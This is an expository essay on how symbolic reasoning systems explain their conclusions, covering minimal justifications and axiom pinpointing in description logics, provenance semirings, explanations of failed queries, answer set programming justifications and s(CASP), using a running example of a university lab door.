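An auditor who cannot see how an engine records its steps can still look for a minimal set of stored statements that supports a conclusion, meaning a set that would no longer be enough if any statement were removed. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in description logics, a family of logics for defining categories and the relations between them. SNOMED, a catalogue of medical terms written in such a logic, held more than 350,000 statements when Baader, Peñaloza and Suntisrivaraporn reported in *Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+* that it wrongly implied that amputating a finger is a kind of arm amputation. Correcting the error required finding the few statements responsible. Schlobach and Cornet (2003), in *Non-Standard Reasoning Services for the Debugging of Description Logic Terminologies*, named this task axiom pinpointing,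 an axiom being a stored statement.

The usual result is a minimal justification, a set of premises that entails a conclusion but no longer does if any member is removed. In symbols, J is a minimal justification for α in a knowledge base K if J ⊆ K, J ⊨ α, and no proper subset of J entails α. Cycorp uses "justification" much more broadly, for any list of supports behind an answer. *Justification Oriented Proofs in OWL*, by Horridge, Parsia and Sattler, calls minimal justifications the dominant form of explanation in editors for OWL, the standard web language based on description logics. They are appealing because they are short, with fewer than ten statements on average in SNOMED.

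In the door example, "Ada may enter the lab" has two minimal justifications, {a1, r1, r2} and {a2, r3}, which share no premise. A conclusion like this, with more than one sufficient set of grounds, is called overdetermined.

The example stops at "may enter" because the definition works only for monotonic logics, and "Ada is let in" depends on a default rule.

Contradictions also have minimal sets of premises. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) defines an unsatisfiable core as a set of clauses that cannot all be true together, and a minimal one as a core that becomes satisfiable if any clause is removed. Rules 1 to 4 of the laboratory's Monday rota form a minimal core. A rota becomes possible if the university drops any one of them, but not if it drops rule 5 or 6 instead. The core that DRAT-trim outputs is not necessarily minimal, because it lists the clauses that one particular proof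 used.

If we add "Ada may not enter the lab" to the door's statements, each justification together with that denial forms a minimal core. Methods for finding one therefore also find the other. Researchers have extended these methods to the inputs of neural classifiers.

### Deleting premises one at a time

The simplest way to find a justification is to start with the whole knowledge base and try to do without each statement in turn. If the conclusion still follows, the statement stays out. If not, the program puts it back. For the door, in the order in which the statements appear, this gives:

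| Statement removed | Does "Ada may enter the lab" still follow? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | yes | stays out |
| a2 | no | goes back |
| r1 | yes | stays out |
| r2 | yes | stays out |
| r3 | no | goes back |
| r4 | yes | stays out |
| r5 | yes | stays out |

The result is {a2, r3}. One pass is enough because a statement that the program could not remove from a larger set is still necessary in a smaller one.

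If the program tries a2 before a1, it removes a2 and then has to keep a1, r1 and r2. Peñaloza (2020) points out in *Axiom Pinpointing* that the order of removal determines which justification the user sees. That order is unrelated to how the engine reached its answer. The door's backward engine relied on Ada's professorship, but deleting premises in the listed order leaves a justification based on her being a fire warden. This is a good reason to let her in, but it would be a false account of the run.

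### Six ways to keep Ada out

To find all the justifications, programs often use hitting sets, which Reiter applied to the diagnosis of faulty systems in 1987. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection. For the door, the method works as follows:

1. Find one justification by deletion, here {a2, r3}.
2. Remove a2 and look for a justification among the remaining statements. Then put a2 back, remove r3 and look again. Both searches find {a1, r1, r2}.
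3. In each of these two branches, also remove a1, r1 or r2. The conclusion no longer follows, so the branch ends.

This produces six branches, each with two statements removed: {a2, a1}, {a2, r1}, {a2, r2}, {r3, a1}, {r3, r1} and {r3, r2}. The conclusion doesn't follow in any of them, so there is no third justification. A third one would have to lack a member of {a2, r3} and a member of {a1, r1, r2}, since otherwise it would contain a smaller justification. All its statements would then remain in at least one of the six branches, and the conclusion would follow there.

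Each of the six pairs is a minimal repair, a set of statements whose removal blocks the conclusion, though removing only some of them would not. Kazakov and Skočovský explain in *Enumerating Justifications using Resolution* that the relation also holds in reverse, so every minimal hitting set of the repairs is a justification. Many tools use both directions by looking for a set of statements that includes at least one member of every repair found so far and lacks at least one member of every justification found so far. If that set entails the conclusion, the tools extract a new justification from it by deletion. If it doesn't, the statements outside it contain a new repair. The search ends when no such set exists.

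All six repairs keep Ada out, but they affect other people differently. Removing a1 and a2 changes only what the system stores about Ada, while removing r2 and r3 locks out everybody. The university can't determine from logic alone which statement is wrong.

The same method applies wherever statements conflict. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) uses it on noisy statistical tests whose results contradict one another. In one example, result 4 is impossible by itself, and results 1, 2 and 3 cannot all hold. Each minimal repair removes result 4 and one of the other three. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves the same relation between conflicts and repairs for claims written in ordinary language.

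### Calling the reasoner or tracking it

Deletion is called a black-box method because it needs only yes-or-no answers from the reasoner (the term for an inference engine in description logic). Black-box methods work with any reasoner without changes to its code, which is why Protégé, a popular editor for knowledge bases, uses one for its explanations. However, they give no evidence about which premises the reasoner used, because they would produce the same justification for any reasoner that gave the same answers.

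Finding minimal sets of premises can also be slow. Baader and colleagues applied deletion to a version of the medical knowledge base Galen with more than 4,000 statements, and needed over seven hours to explain a single conclusion. Schlobach (2005) found in *Diagnosing Terminologies* that Reiter's algorithm failed on fairly small knowledge bases when it had to treat the reasoner as a black box, but often finished in reasonable time when a specialised program supplied small sets of conflicting statements.

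Glass-box methods change the reasoner so that it keeps track of premises as it works. Ozaki and Peñaloza (2018), in *Consequence-Based Axiom Pinpointing*, attach a label to every derived statement, with "and" (∧) for premises used together and "or" (∨) for alternatives. In the door's forward engine, the labels grow like this:

| Round | Derived statement | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada is staff | a1 ∧ r1 |
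| 1 | Ada may enter the lab | a2 ∧ r3 |
| 2 | Ada may enter the lab | (a2 ∧ r3) ∨ (a1 ∧ r1 ∧ r2) |

The final label is a pinpointing formula, which is true for exactly those subsets of the knowledge base that entail the conclusion. To find out what would happen if Ada retired, the officer can set a1 to false. The part before "or" is still true, so she may still enter. If a2 is also false, the whole formula is false.

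An ordinary forward engine discards the duplicate in round 2, but an engine that tracks every alternative has to keep it. Peñaloza reports that glass-box methods generally have to switch off important optimisations, such as stopping as soon as the reasoner derives the desired conclusion. Some reasoners that would otherwise always finish may then run forever. The modified run therefore differs from the one that produced the user's answer, and the finished formula doesn't show which alternative came first.

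A third approach, called grey-box, tracks premises but never changes a label once it is set. For the forward engine it records {a2, r3}, the premises the engine actually used. Of these methods, only this one can be said to report what the reasoner relied on, provided the tracking happens during the run that produced the answer. The tracking also takes little time. Baader and colleagues' reasoner took about 14 seconds to derive more than 27,000 conclusions from Galen, and about 23 seconds when it also recorded premises. The recorded sets had five statements on average and were only 2.59% larger than minimal ones.

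Grey-box programs usually then use deletion to remove the surplus, and this can spoil the record. Suppose the university adds two rules about a laser:

- r6: Professors are staff and insured.
- r7: Insured staff may use the laser.

The engine might derive "Ada is staff" from r1 and "Ada is insured" from r6, then apply r7. The recorded set is {a1, r1, r6, r7}. Deletion removes r1, because r6 also implies that Ada is staff. The smaller set {a1, r6, r7} is a minimal justification, but it omits a rule that the engine used. An auditor who wants to know which rules the engine used should keep the larger set.

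### Forty rules and 1,024 justifications

An overdetermined conclusion can have far more than two justifications. Suppose a training scheme has ten steps, and trainees can complete each one by taking a course or an exam. Each option has two rules, one that admits trainees to it and one that promotes those who take it, so the scheme has 40 rules. A justification for "everyone who starts the scheme can finish it" contains the two rules for either the course or the exam at each step, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, justifications of 20 rules each. Baader and colleagues use a similar example with three statements per step.

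The pinpointing formula is much shorter than that list. If c and c′ are the two course rules for a step and e and e′ are its exam rules, the formula for that step is

(c ∧ c′) ∨ (e ∧ e′)

and joining ten such formulas with "and" uses each of the 40 rules once. The repairs are also much easier to survey. Blocking the conclusion takes one course rule and one exam rule from the same step, which gives four repairs per step and only 40 altogether. But the opposite can happen too. Ten justifications of two statements each, with no statement in common, have 1,024 minimal repairs.

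Numbers like these occur in practice. Kazakov and Skočovský were the first to compute every justification for all 5,415,670 conclusions in SNOMED that one category falls under another, which took about 21 hours. One conclusion had 942,658 justifications. On a smaller set of 468,478 SNOMED conclusions, their method finished in under an hour, while none of the rival tools found every justification even in 24 hours.

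Some problems remain hard however good the software is. In EL+, the simple description logic that Baader and colleagues studied, finding one justification takes polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the knowledge base's size. Deciding whether a justification with at most n statements exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time in the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can list all the justifications in time polynomial in the combined size of the knowledge base and the list. Even when the list is short, proving that it is complete may take a very long time.

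These are worst cases, and Kazakov and Skočovský found a smallest justification for each of the 468,478 conclusions in about 25 minutes. But a tool that stops listing justifications at a time limit should report that it did. Otherwise the university might remove one statement from each listed justification and wrongly conclude that Ada can no longer get in.

### When one statement hides a second reason

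The number of justifications also depends on how the authors divided their knowledge into statements. Suppose the knowledge base contains only three:

- a1: Ada is a professor.
- p: Professors may enter the lab and are fire wardens.
- r3: Fire wardens may enter the lab.

The only minimal justification for "Ada may enter the lab" is {a1, p}. A second argument reaches the same conclusion, because p also makes Ada a fire warden and r3 lets fire wardens in. But its premises, {a1, p, r3}, aren't a minimal set, because a1 and p are already enough. Researchers call this masking, and it matters when someone tries to correct the premises. If the university strikes "may enter the lab" from p, Ada can still get in because of r3, which wasn't in the complete list of justifications.

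Laconic justifications solve this problem by working with parts of statements. Horridge and colleagues define a laconic justification as one whose statements have no superfluous parts and are as weak as possible. Ada's entry now has two:

- Ada is a professor, and professors may enter the lab.
- Ada is a professor, professors are fire wardens, and fire wardens may enter the lab.

A precise justification also splits the parts into separate small statements, so that an editor can correct one without disturbing the others.

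This gives a better account of what the conclusion depends on, but it introduces statements that nobody entered, such as "Professors are fire wardens". A tool that displays such a statement should also show the original p and its author. The reasoner also may not have worked with the same parts.

### How five statements abolish the human race

A justification lists premises without the steps that connect them to the conclusion, and those steps can be very hard to see. Horridge and colleagues give an example from a real knowledge base, which implied that nothing can be a person:

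1. No person is a movie.
2. Everything R-rated is a "CatMovie", a category of movies.
3. Every CatMovie is a movie.
4. Something is R-rated if, and only if, it has a thriller script or every violence level it has is high.
5. Anything that has a violence level is a movie.

The surprising step comes from line 4. Something with no violence level satisfies "every violence level it has is high", because it has no level that could fail the condition. It is therefore R-rated, and so a movie by lines 2 and 3. Anything with a violence level is a movie by line 5. So everything is a movie, and by line 1 there are no people.

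Many readers had trouble with this justification, and some doubted that it was a justification at all. Readers also had trouble with another, which contains fifteen statements about a man called Mick, including one about his pet and several about his white van. Together, the statements imply that the *Daily Mirror* is a newspaper, because Mick reads it and men who drive white vans read only tabloids.

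In an exploratory study, Horridge and colleagues observed that people from a variety of backgrounds understood many justifications from real knowledge bases but found others difficult or impossible. They suggested that readers probably either miss an intermediate conclusion, such as "everything is a movie", or get lost in a long list of different kinds of statement. *Justification Oriented Proofs in OWL* gives no scores or number of participants for that study, so it doesn't show how common the hard cases are.

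Their remedy is to build a proof after finding the justification. A program looks for intermediate conclusions, called lemmas, that could replace some premises, and keeps a replacement only if it lowers a difficulty score. The score rises by 50 points, for example, if the premises imply that some category contains everything but this is not itself a premise. For the movie example, the program inserts "everything is a movie" and then explains that lemma with further lemmas. On eight of nine knowledge bases, building a proof took less than four seconds on average. On the ninth it took about four minutes, compared with about one second for finding the justification.

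Such a proof can help a reader a lot, though the paper's only evidence of this is favourable comments at poster sessions. The proof is not evidence of what the reasoner did, because the program works with any unmodified reasoner and picks the proof's steps by their difficulty score. One justification can also have several such proofs.

Some reasoners do record their steps. *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2020) takes proofs from ELK, a reasoner that returns the rule applications it made while reasoning. ELK took every step in such a proof, although the shortest proof in the record may not be the one that first produced the answer. Finding the shortest proof is again NP-complete. The problem is easier if the proof must be a tree, which repeats the derivation of an intermediate result each time it uses that result.

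Alrabbaa and colleagues also built proofs using "forgetting", which eliminates terms from the statements while preserving what follows about the remaining ones. These proofs were often simpler than ELK's by several measures. A designer may therefore have to choose between a proof that is easier to read and one that comes from the reasoner's actual inferences.

### Justifications and the five tests

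| Explanation | Validity | Use | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One justification found by a black-box method | strong | no evidence | misleading if there are others |
| All justifications | strong | no evidence | strong |
| Premises recorded at the first derivation | strong if the reasoner is sound | strong | weak |

The method's strength is that a justification, by definition, entails its conclusion. A faulty reasoner could still return a wrong "yes" during deletion, but the final set is usually small enough for a second reasoner to check quickly.

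A single justification, like a single proof trace, shows little about which premises the conclusion depends on. With the full list of justifications, the officer can look for premises that appear in every one, because these are the only premises whose removal alone would block the conclusion. Ada's case has none, but the six repairs show which pairs of premises to remove in a withdrawal experiment.

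Researchers sometimes discard this information for convenience. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) tests whether language models can identify the premises behind a conclusion, and uses only the smallest justification as the correct answer. If Ada's case were in the test, the answer key would contain {a2, r3}, and a model that correctly cited her professorship would not match it.

Together, all the justifications cover every stored statement that supports the conclusion, but they omit search order, time limits and assumptions in the engine's code. They also do not explain why Ada may enter and somebody else may not, a kind of question that *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) formalises for description logics. Their wording is rarely unfaithful, because an ordinary justification quotes the stored statements exactly.

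### Adding and multiplying premises

Database researchers developed a fuller record of the ways in which stored facts can produce an answer. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, in *Provenance Semirings*, represent it as a polynomial, with multiplication for facts used together and addition for alternatives. If we treat rules in the same way as facts, the polynomial for "Ada may enter the lab" is

a1·r1·r2 + a2·r3

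This resembles the pinpointing formula, but we can also replace the letters with values and calculate. The values must form a commutative semiring, which means they have an addition and a multiplication that obey most of the usual rules of arithmetic. We can answer different questions by choosing different operations. In the table, checking takes five minutes for a1, two for a2, and one for each rule. The university's trust is 0.9 in a1, 0.6 in a2, and 1 in each rule.

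| Question | "Multiply" means | "Add" means | Result for Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many derivations are there? | multiply | add | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| How quickly could somebody check one? | add the minutes | take the smaller | the smaller of 7 and 3, or 3 minutes |
| How far can we trust the conclusion? | take the smaller | take the larger | the larger of 0.9 and 0.6, or 0.9 |

Extending semiring provenance to description logics is not straightforward. In *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics*, Bourgaux, Ozaki and Peñaloza (2023) found that their version has all the properties they wanted if adding a value to itself or multiplying it by itself leaves it unchanged (x + x = x and x × x = x). The trust calculation meets that condition, but counting derivations and adding up minutes do not.

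Polynomials also keep derivations that a minimal justification hides. In the laser example, Ada is staff either by a1 and r1 or by a1 and r6, and she is insured by a1 and r6. The polynomial for "Ada may use the laser" is therefore

(a1·r1 + a1·r6)·(a1·r6)·r7 = a1²·r1·r6·r7 + a1²·r6²·r7

A square means that a derivation used a premise twice. The first term represents the derivation in which the engine used r1, the rule that deletion removed. A pinpointing formula for the same conclusion can be shortened to a1 ∧ r6 ∧ r7, because any set of statements that makes the longer alternative true also makes the shorter one true.

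The record can become infinite. If all staff are employees under one rule and all employees are staff under another, a derivation can alternate between the two rules any number of times. Green and colleagues handle such cases with infinite series instead of polynomials.

But a polynomial doesn't record a particular run. Bourgaux and colleagues deliberately define provenance independently of any reasoning algorithm, so the door's forward and backward engines have the same polynomial for Ada's right to enter. An engine could print that polynomial and mark the term it used. The security officer would then know why the engine concluded that Ada may enter and which changes would stop that conclusion from following.

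## Explaining conclusions that were not reached or that rest on missing information

A polynomial with the used term marked would explain why Ada may enter the lab, but not why the door opened. Rule r4 also requires that she is not known to be suspended, and her proof trace records the failed search that satisfied this condition in only one line.

Refusals are harder to explain than successes because the explanation has to account for every way a proof might have gone, not just one proof that worked. Suppose Hugo, who does not appear in the knowledge base, walks up to the door and it stays shut. The backward engine tried r2 and found no sign that he is a professor, then tried r3 and found no sign that he is a fire warden. A trace of successful steps would contain nothing to explain why he can't come in.

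The search log lists Hugo's two dead ends, which answer his question well. But in a large knowledge base, the log is far too long to read, and many of its dead ends are nonsense, such as an attempt to prove that a man is his own father. Čyras and colleagues treat "why not?" as a different kind of question from "why?", and researchers have developed separate methods for answering it.

### Proofs with gaps

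*WhyNot* (2002) describes a tool that explains a failed query by looking for proofs that would work if a few more facts were true. Chalupsky and Russ built it for the PowerLoom reasoning system and also used it on a version of Cyc with over a million facts and 35,000 rules.

In their example, the system cannot tell whether a man called Fred speaks German. It knows that Phil is Fred's parent and that German is the national language of Germany. It also has rules that connect a person's languages to citizenship, birthplace and parents. WhyNot returns two partial proofs:

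- If Phil was born in Germany, German is his native language, so Fred speaks it too (score 0.708).
- If Fred is a German citizen, he speaks German (score 0.556).

Each proof has one gap, but the first scores higher because the knowledge base already contains a larger share of the facts it needs. A known fact counts as 1, an unknown one as 0 and a false one as −1. The program takes a weighted average of the values of a rule's conditions, rejects the combination if any condition is false, and gives longer chains lower scores. Without such scoring, it could always offer the useless proof that Fred speaks German if Fred speaks German.

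WhyNot produces these partial proofs in a separate search, so they don't record the failed attempt. An ordinary search stops checking a rule as soon as one condition fails, whereas WhyNot goes on to check the others. It also divides its remaining time equally among the rules that might apply, because otherwise some would never be tried. To investigate a failed Cyc query, it fetches Cyc's statements and reasons about them in PowerLoom instead of using Cyc's engine. A partial proof therefore suggests what the knowledge base may lack, but Cyc could have failed for another reason. Chalupsky and Russ list timeouts, limits on search depth and software bugs among the causes.

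A gap can mislead even as a guide to the knowledge base. Cyc could not answer whether anthrax can lethally infect animals. WhyNot found a rule that an organism that infects one type of host also infects its subtypes, and the fact that anthrax infects mammals. The missing statement was "animals are a type of mammal", which is false, so filling the gap would have added an error to Cyc. The actual problem was that the question covered too broad a category.

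### A situation in which the answer is no

A counter-model is a possible situation in which everything in the knowledge base is true and the conclusion is false. For "Hugo may enter the lab", one counter-model is a situation in which Hugo is a passer-by who holds no post at the university and may not enter. This is consistent with all the stored facts and rules about entry, so they do not entail that he may enter. One counter-model is enough to show this, however many proofs the engine might have tried.

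Counter-models could also prevent the error in which the engine ran out of time and Ada was let in despite her overdue test. Suppose the engine may apply r4 only after producing a counter-model, a situation that is consistent with the other statements and in which Ada is not suspended. Such a situation was easy to describe before her test became overdue. Once the test is overdue, none exists, so the engine would keep the door shut even if it ran out of time.

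Chalupsky and Russ credit Deborah McGuinness with using counter-examples to explain failed queries in description logics. Most of these logics are decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether the answer is yes or no. In more expressive languages, an engine may find neither a proof nor a counter-example.

Many description-logic reasoners answer a question by trying to build a counter-model, so the counter-model is also a record of what the engine did. With other reasoners, it shows only that the knowledge base does not settle the question. A counter-model is also of little help to Hugo, who learns that he might be a passer-by but not what he would need to get in.

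### Facts that would have been enough

Abduction addresses Hugo's practical question by working backwards from the desired conclusion to facts that would support it. *Rethinking Explanations* defines an abductive hypothesis for a conclusion Q and a knowledge base K as a set of facts H that meets three conditions:

1. K and H together are consistent.
2. K and H together entail Q.
3. No smaller part of H would do.

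For "Hugo may enter", the hypotheses include "Hugo is a professor" and "Hugo is a fire warden". In the paper's own example, a company hires qualified people who are AI experts, and anyone who publishes or works in an AI field counts as an AI expert. Alice and Bob are both qualified, but Alice publishes in machine learning and Bob in mathematics. The company hires Alice but not Bob. Bob would also have been hired if he had published or worked in machine learning, or if mathematics were an AI field. Logic alone does not make the hypothesis about mathematics any worse than the others.

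Abduction identifies what the knowledge base lacks, regardless of what the engine did. It covers only refusals that extra facts could reverse. When Ada's overdue test keeps her out, adding facts won't get her in, because the obstacle is a fact already in the knowledge base.

### Why Alice and not Bob?

Bob probably wants to know how he differs from Alice. He could compare a justification for her success with a hypothesis for his own, but *Rethinking Explanations* does the comparison for him. The method takes the premises behind "Alice was hired" and the premises that would have supported "Bob was hired", then removes whatever they share. It also removes matching pairs, such as "Alice is qualified" and "Bob is qualified". What remains goes into three lists:

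- what was true of Alice: she publishes in machine learning;
- what was true and relevant only for Bob: nothing;
- what was missing for Bob: that he publishes in machine learning.

A fourth list covers conflicts. If the company's knowledge base also includes the rule that no theorist is an AI expert, the missing fact would contradict Bob's record as a theorist. The explanation then has to list the facts that cause the conflict, such as his publications in mathematics.

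When several explanations are available, the method prefers the one in which the two cases look most alike. An explanation in which Bob would have worked in machine learning scores worse, since it compares his job with her publications. This preference makes sense for readers, but it is unrelated to which facts the engine used. In the university door example, "Ada is a professor and Hugo is not known to be" scores the same as "Ada is a fire warden and Hugo is not known to be." Both correctly describe the difference in the knowledge base, but only one matches the backward engine's run.

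A contrastive explanation can also identify a rule that somebody might want to remove. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) gives the example of a 25-year-old donkey. Old donkeys are sold unless they are musicians, donkeys are musicians unless they are sold, and no donkey over 21 may be a musician. Somebody who asks why the owner sold this donkey instead of making it a musician learns that the age limit is the reason, because without it the donkey could have been a musician.

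### Two answers and no reason to prefer either

Without the age limit, the donkey's rules would allow two outcomes and favour neither. Programs like this are common in answer set programming, in which the programmer describes a problem as a list of rules and a solver looks for solutions. The smallest example has two rules:

- p if not q.
- q if not p.

We can read p as "Ada is on call tonight" and q as "Ben is on call tonight". Each is on call if the other isn't. To establish p, a simple backward engine has to rule out q, which requires establishing p, so it would never finish.

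A solver instead guesses which statements are true and then checks the guess. It deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the guess contradicts, drops the remaining "not" conditions, and works out what follows from the rules that are left. If the result matches the guess, the guess is a stable model, also called an answer set.

| Guess | Rules that remain | What they produce | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
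| neither | "p" and "q" | p and q | no |
| p | "p" | p | yes |
| q | "q" | q | yes |
| both | none | nothing | no |

The program has two stable models, one with Ada on call (p) and one with Ben on call (q). If the solver returns Ada's, we can say that p holds because q doesn't, and that q doesn't hold because p does. The same argument with p and q swapped supports Ben's. No derivation from the rules explains why the solver returned one model rather than the other. The cause may be as trivial as the order in which it tried p and q.

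*Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* (Fandinno and Schulz, 2018) accepts that the only obvious answer to why a stable model is a solution is that it meets the definition of one, and surveys two decades of attempts to give a better answer. One of these, LABAS, treats explanation as a debate. Suppose a program has two rules: p holds if q does not, and q holds if p does not. It has two stable models, the first with only p true and the second with only q true. The argument for p relies on "not q", so the argument for q attacks it, and the argument for p attacks back in the same way, forming an infinite tree. The tree that explains why p is true in the first model also explains why p is false in the second if we swap its plus and minus signs.

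#### Marking the guess

In *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics*, Pontelli, Son and Elkhatib (2008) deal with the circle by marking where it was broken. Their "off-line justification" is a graph that leads from a statement to its grounds. Each path ends in a stored fact, a statement that no rule could make true, or the word "assume", unless it enters a circle of false statements that depend on one another. For Ada's rota, the graph runs from p to "not q" to "assume".

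If we delete the second rule, p still holds because q doesn't, but the graph changes. No rule can now make q true, so the path ends at q without an assumption. The word "assume" therefore distinguishes two kinds of absence that look alike in an ordinary trace. In the door example, the path from "Ada is not known to be suspended" leads to her safety test and ends there because no rule or fact could make the test overdue.

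The method restricts which assumptions can be made. It first computes what it can settle without assumptions, which for the two-rule program is nothing. It may then assume that some of the unsettled statements are false, provided that this settles everything else and yields the stable model in question. Assuming that q is false meets this condition, because the first rule then gives p.

The graph still does not record the solver's work. Only false statements may be assumptions, so the graph is the same whether the solver guessed "p is true" or "q is false". It correctly shows that the program left a choice open, but not which choice the solver made. *Generating explanations for answer set programming applications* (2021) appropriately claims only that such a justification gives "a possible reason" for a statement's truth value.

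Pontelli and colleagues also developed on-line justifications for programmers who need to know what the solver did. These explain a statement in the middle of a run, so a programmer can pause the solver when, for example, there are reasons to make a statement both true and false, and see where each reason came from. Pontelli and colleagues prefer this to a full search log, which mixes work on one statement with work on all the others. Eiter and colleagues find that most explanation methods for answer set programming are instead post hoc, so they have to reconstruct reasoning that the solver has already done.

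### Proving that nothing was found

The system s(CASP), which advised Peter against laser surgery, starts from a question, like the door's backward engine. Its justification tree comes from the search that answered the question, so the system does not have to reconstruct anything. Unlike the door's trace, the tree can also show in positive steps that something is absent.

To do this, s(CASP) writes a "dual" for every rule before it starts, stating when that rule's conclusion fails. The dual of r5, the only rule about suspension, would be "anyone without an overdue safety test is not suspended". The engine can then prove the negative goal as it proves any other. In s(CASP)'s default wording, the fourth line of Ada's trace would become something like "there is no evidence that Ada is suspended, because there is no evidence that she has an overdue safety test". If the search stopped early, it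 would produce no such proof, so the system couldn't open the door.

Showing missing evidence is important in medicine. Arias and colleagues tested s(CASP) on a program that encodes almost 80 pages of guidance on chronic heart failure. When the program recommends drugs called ACE inhibitors, the explanation includes lines stating that there is no evidence of pregnancy or a history of angioedema (a dangerous swelling). A doctor can then check whether anyone asked about them. A rival tool, xclingo, omits such lines. Producing the explanations slowed s(CASP) by at most 15%.

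The default wording also distinguishes two kinds of negation. "There is no evidence that" means that the system could not establish something, while "it is not the case that" means that the knowledge base supports its denial. But programmers can replace these phrases. In one of the paper's examples, the default statement that there is no evidence that Bob is at home becomes "Bob does not stay at home", which loses the distinction.

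The system handles circular rules by detecting when a goal leads back to itself. If the loop passes through an even number of negations, as it does for p and q, the goal succeeds and the tree records this. Eiter and colleagues print its answer for the donkey without the age limit. The donkey is sold partly because there is no evidence that it is a musician, which in turn is because "it is assumed that 'sold' holds". On a quick reading, this argues that the donkey is sold because it is sold, although the tree explicitly marks "sold" as an assumption.

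A question can also determine which model the user sees. If the manager asks s(CASP) whether Ada is on call, it answers yes and gives a supporting tree, and it does the same if asked about Ben. Each tree is faithful to the search that produced it, but someone who asks only one question could easily believe that the rules determine who is on call.

### Does s(CASP) meet the requirements for trustworthy AI?

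Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* that s(CASP) supports the 16 abilities that Lenat and Marcus require of a trustworthy AI. On their scorecard, s(CASP) gets full marks for 15 abilities and partial marks for analogy, while Cyc gets full marks for seven.

The claim is strongest for deduction. Lenat and Marcus ask a system to distinguish failing to conclude something from concluding that it is false, and the two forms of negation in s(CASP) make this distinction. The case on explanation is good but incomplete. A justification tree shows the steps, but Tudor and colleagues don't say how it would show who supplied the premises, and some branches end in an assumption instead of a basic fact.

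On other points, Tudor and colleagues change the test. Lenat and Marcus use "quantifier-fluency" to mean understanding that "every Swede has a king" refers to one king but "every Swede has a mother" refers to many mothers. Tudor and colleagues redefine it as coping with missing information, a useful but different ability, and show that s(CASP) can consider both possibilities when nobody knows whether a family counts as large.

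Their argument about pros and cons also applies to "why not?" questions. If s(CASP) cannot prove a goal, they write, the user can ask for its negation, which "must succeed", and read the reason from that proof. An example by Arias and colleagues shows that this is not always true. The example adds a third rule, "r if not r", to the two rules about p and q. The new rule contradicts itself, because r would have to hold exactly when it doesn't. The program then has no stable model, so s(CASP) can prove neither p nor "not p". Both proofs fail because of the third rule, which doesn't mention p.

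The scorecard also gives s(CASP) full marks for speed and broad knowledge, and fails Cyc on both. Yet the paper concludes that s(CASP) must run more efficiently before it is a truly reliable AI, and that it needs a large store of common sense "like Cyc already possesses". Its uses include a commercial guide to the drug clozapine, certified in Europe as a medical device. s(CASP) explains missing information better than most of its rivals, but the paper does not show that it meets the full list.

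### Three kinds of "no"

When the door refuses Hugo, "no" could mean any of three things, and each calls for a different explanation.

| Kind of "no" | What happened at the door | What an honest explanation must state |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The knowledge base entails that Hugo may not enter, because he is a visitor and visitors may not enter | The proof that he may not enter, including any default rule it relies on |
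| Not provable | No proof exists that he may enter, and none that he may not | That the search was complete, or a counter-model, and whether the system treats missing facts as false |
| Not found in the time allowed | The engine stopped before it had tried everything | The limit it reached and what it left untried, with no verdict on whether he may enter |

A refutation is the easiest case to explain because it comes with its own proof, though that proof can be hard to read. When a solver reports that a program has no stable model, some tools can log a certificate, as satisfiability solvers do. Eiter and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to turn such evidence into an explanation a non-expert would accept. If a map can't be coloured with three colours because four of its countries all border one another, people want to be shown those four countries. Finding such an explanation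 automatically is an open problem.

For the second kind, how the system treats missing facts matters as much as how it searches. PowerLoom, which assumes that its knowledge is incomplete, would answer "unknown" to the question about Hugo. The door refuses him because the same information is missing. Its explanation should include that reason, and could add the facts that would have let him in.

The kind of "no" also affects what Hugo should do next. If the system refuted his claim, he has to dispute a fact or a rule. If it found his claim unprovable, he may only need to provide evidence that he is a fire warden. If it ran out of time, he can request another run.

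A "no" from a stable model fits none of the three cases. When the solver returns the rota with Ada on call, it reports that Ben is not on call. But the rules don't refute the claim that he is, the search was complete, and he is on call in another stable model. An honest answer to Ben would be that the rules allow either rota and the solver picked this one.

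## Explanations rewritten for the reader

A trace can record a system's reasoning accurately and still be of little use to the person who asked for it. In *Explanation and dialogue*, Gilbert (1989) reviewed complaints about the edited proof traces of early expert systems. The traces followed the layout of the knowledge base, so they often read as poor arguments. They included arithmetic and other internal operations, repeated a deduction each time the engine did, and gave minute detail to people who wanted an overview. They also ignored what the reader already knew. Gilbert thought they helped engineers debug a knowledge base but did little for most users.

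The mildest remedy is to skip steps. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, gave each concept in their program a complexity rating and had users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. If a user at level 3 asks how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, the program answers that the gland raises the level of calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the program adds two more links, bone breakdown and calcium in the urine. The short answer is the same argument with steps left out, and the user can recover many of those steps by asking.

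Other designers departed much further from the trace, and did so on purpose.

### Why the recipe includes baking powder

The Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program, recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its poisonous one. It generated explanations by translating its own code into English. When a doctor asked how it had checked a patient's thyroid function, it listed one question to the user and four operations, such as adding myxedema, a thyroid disease, to "the reasons of reduction". Three of the four operations were record-keeping. The fourth set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, the only hint that the program was about to cut the dose.

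That text passes the test of use, because the program carried out those operations. But it doesn't explain why thyroid disease should affect the dose. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) reports informal trials in which medical students and fellows asked this kind of question. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to answer in person that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The programmers had used such reasons when they wrote the code, but the program didn't need those reasons to run, just as a cook can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

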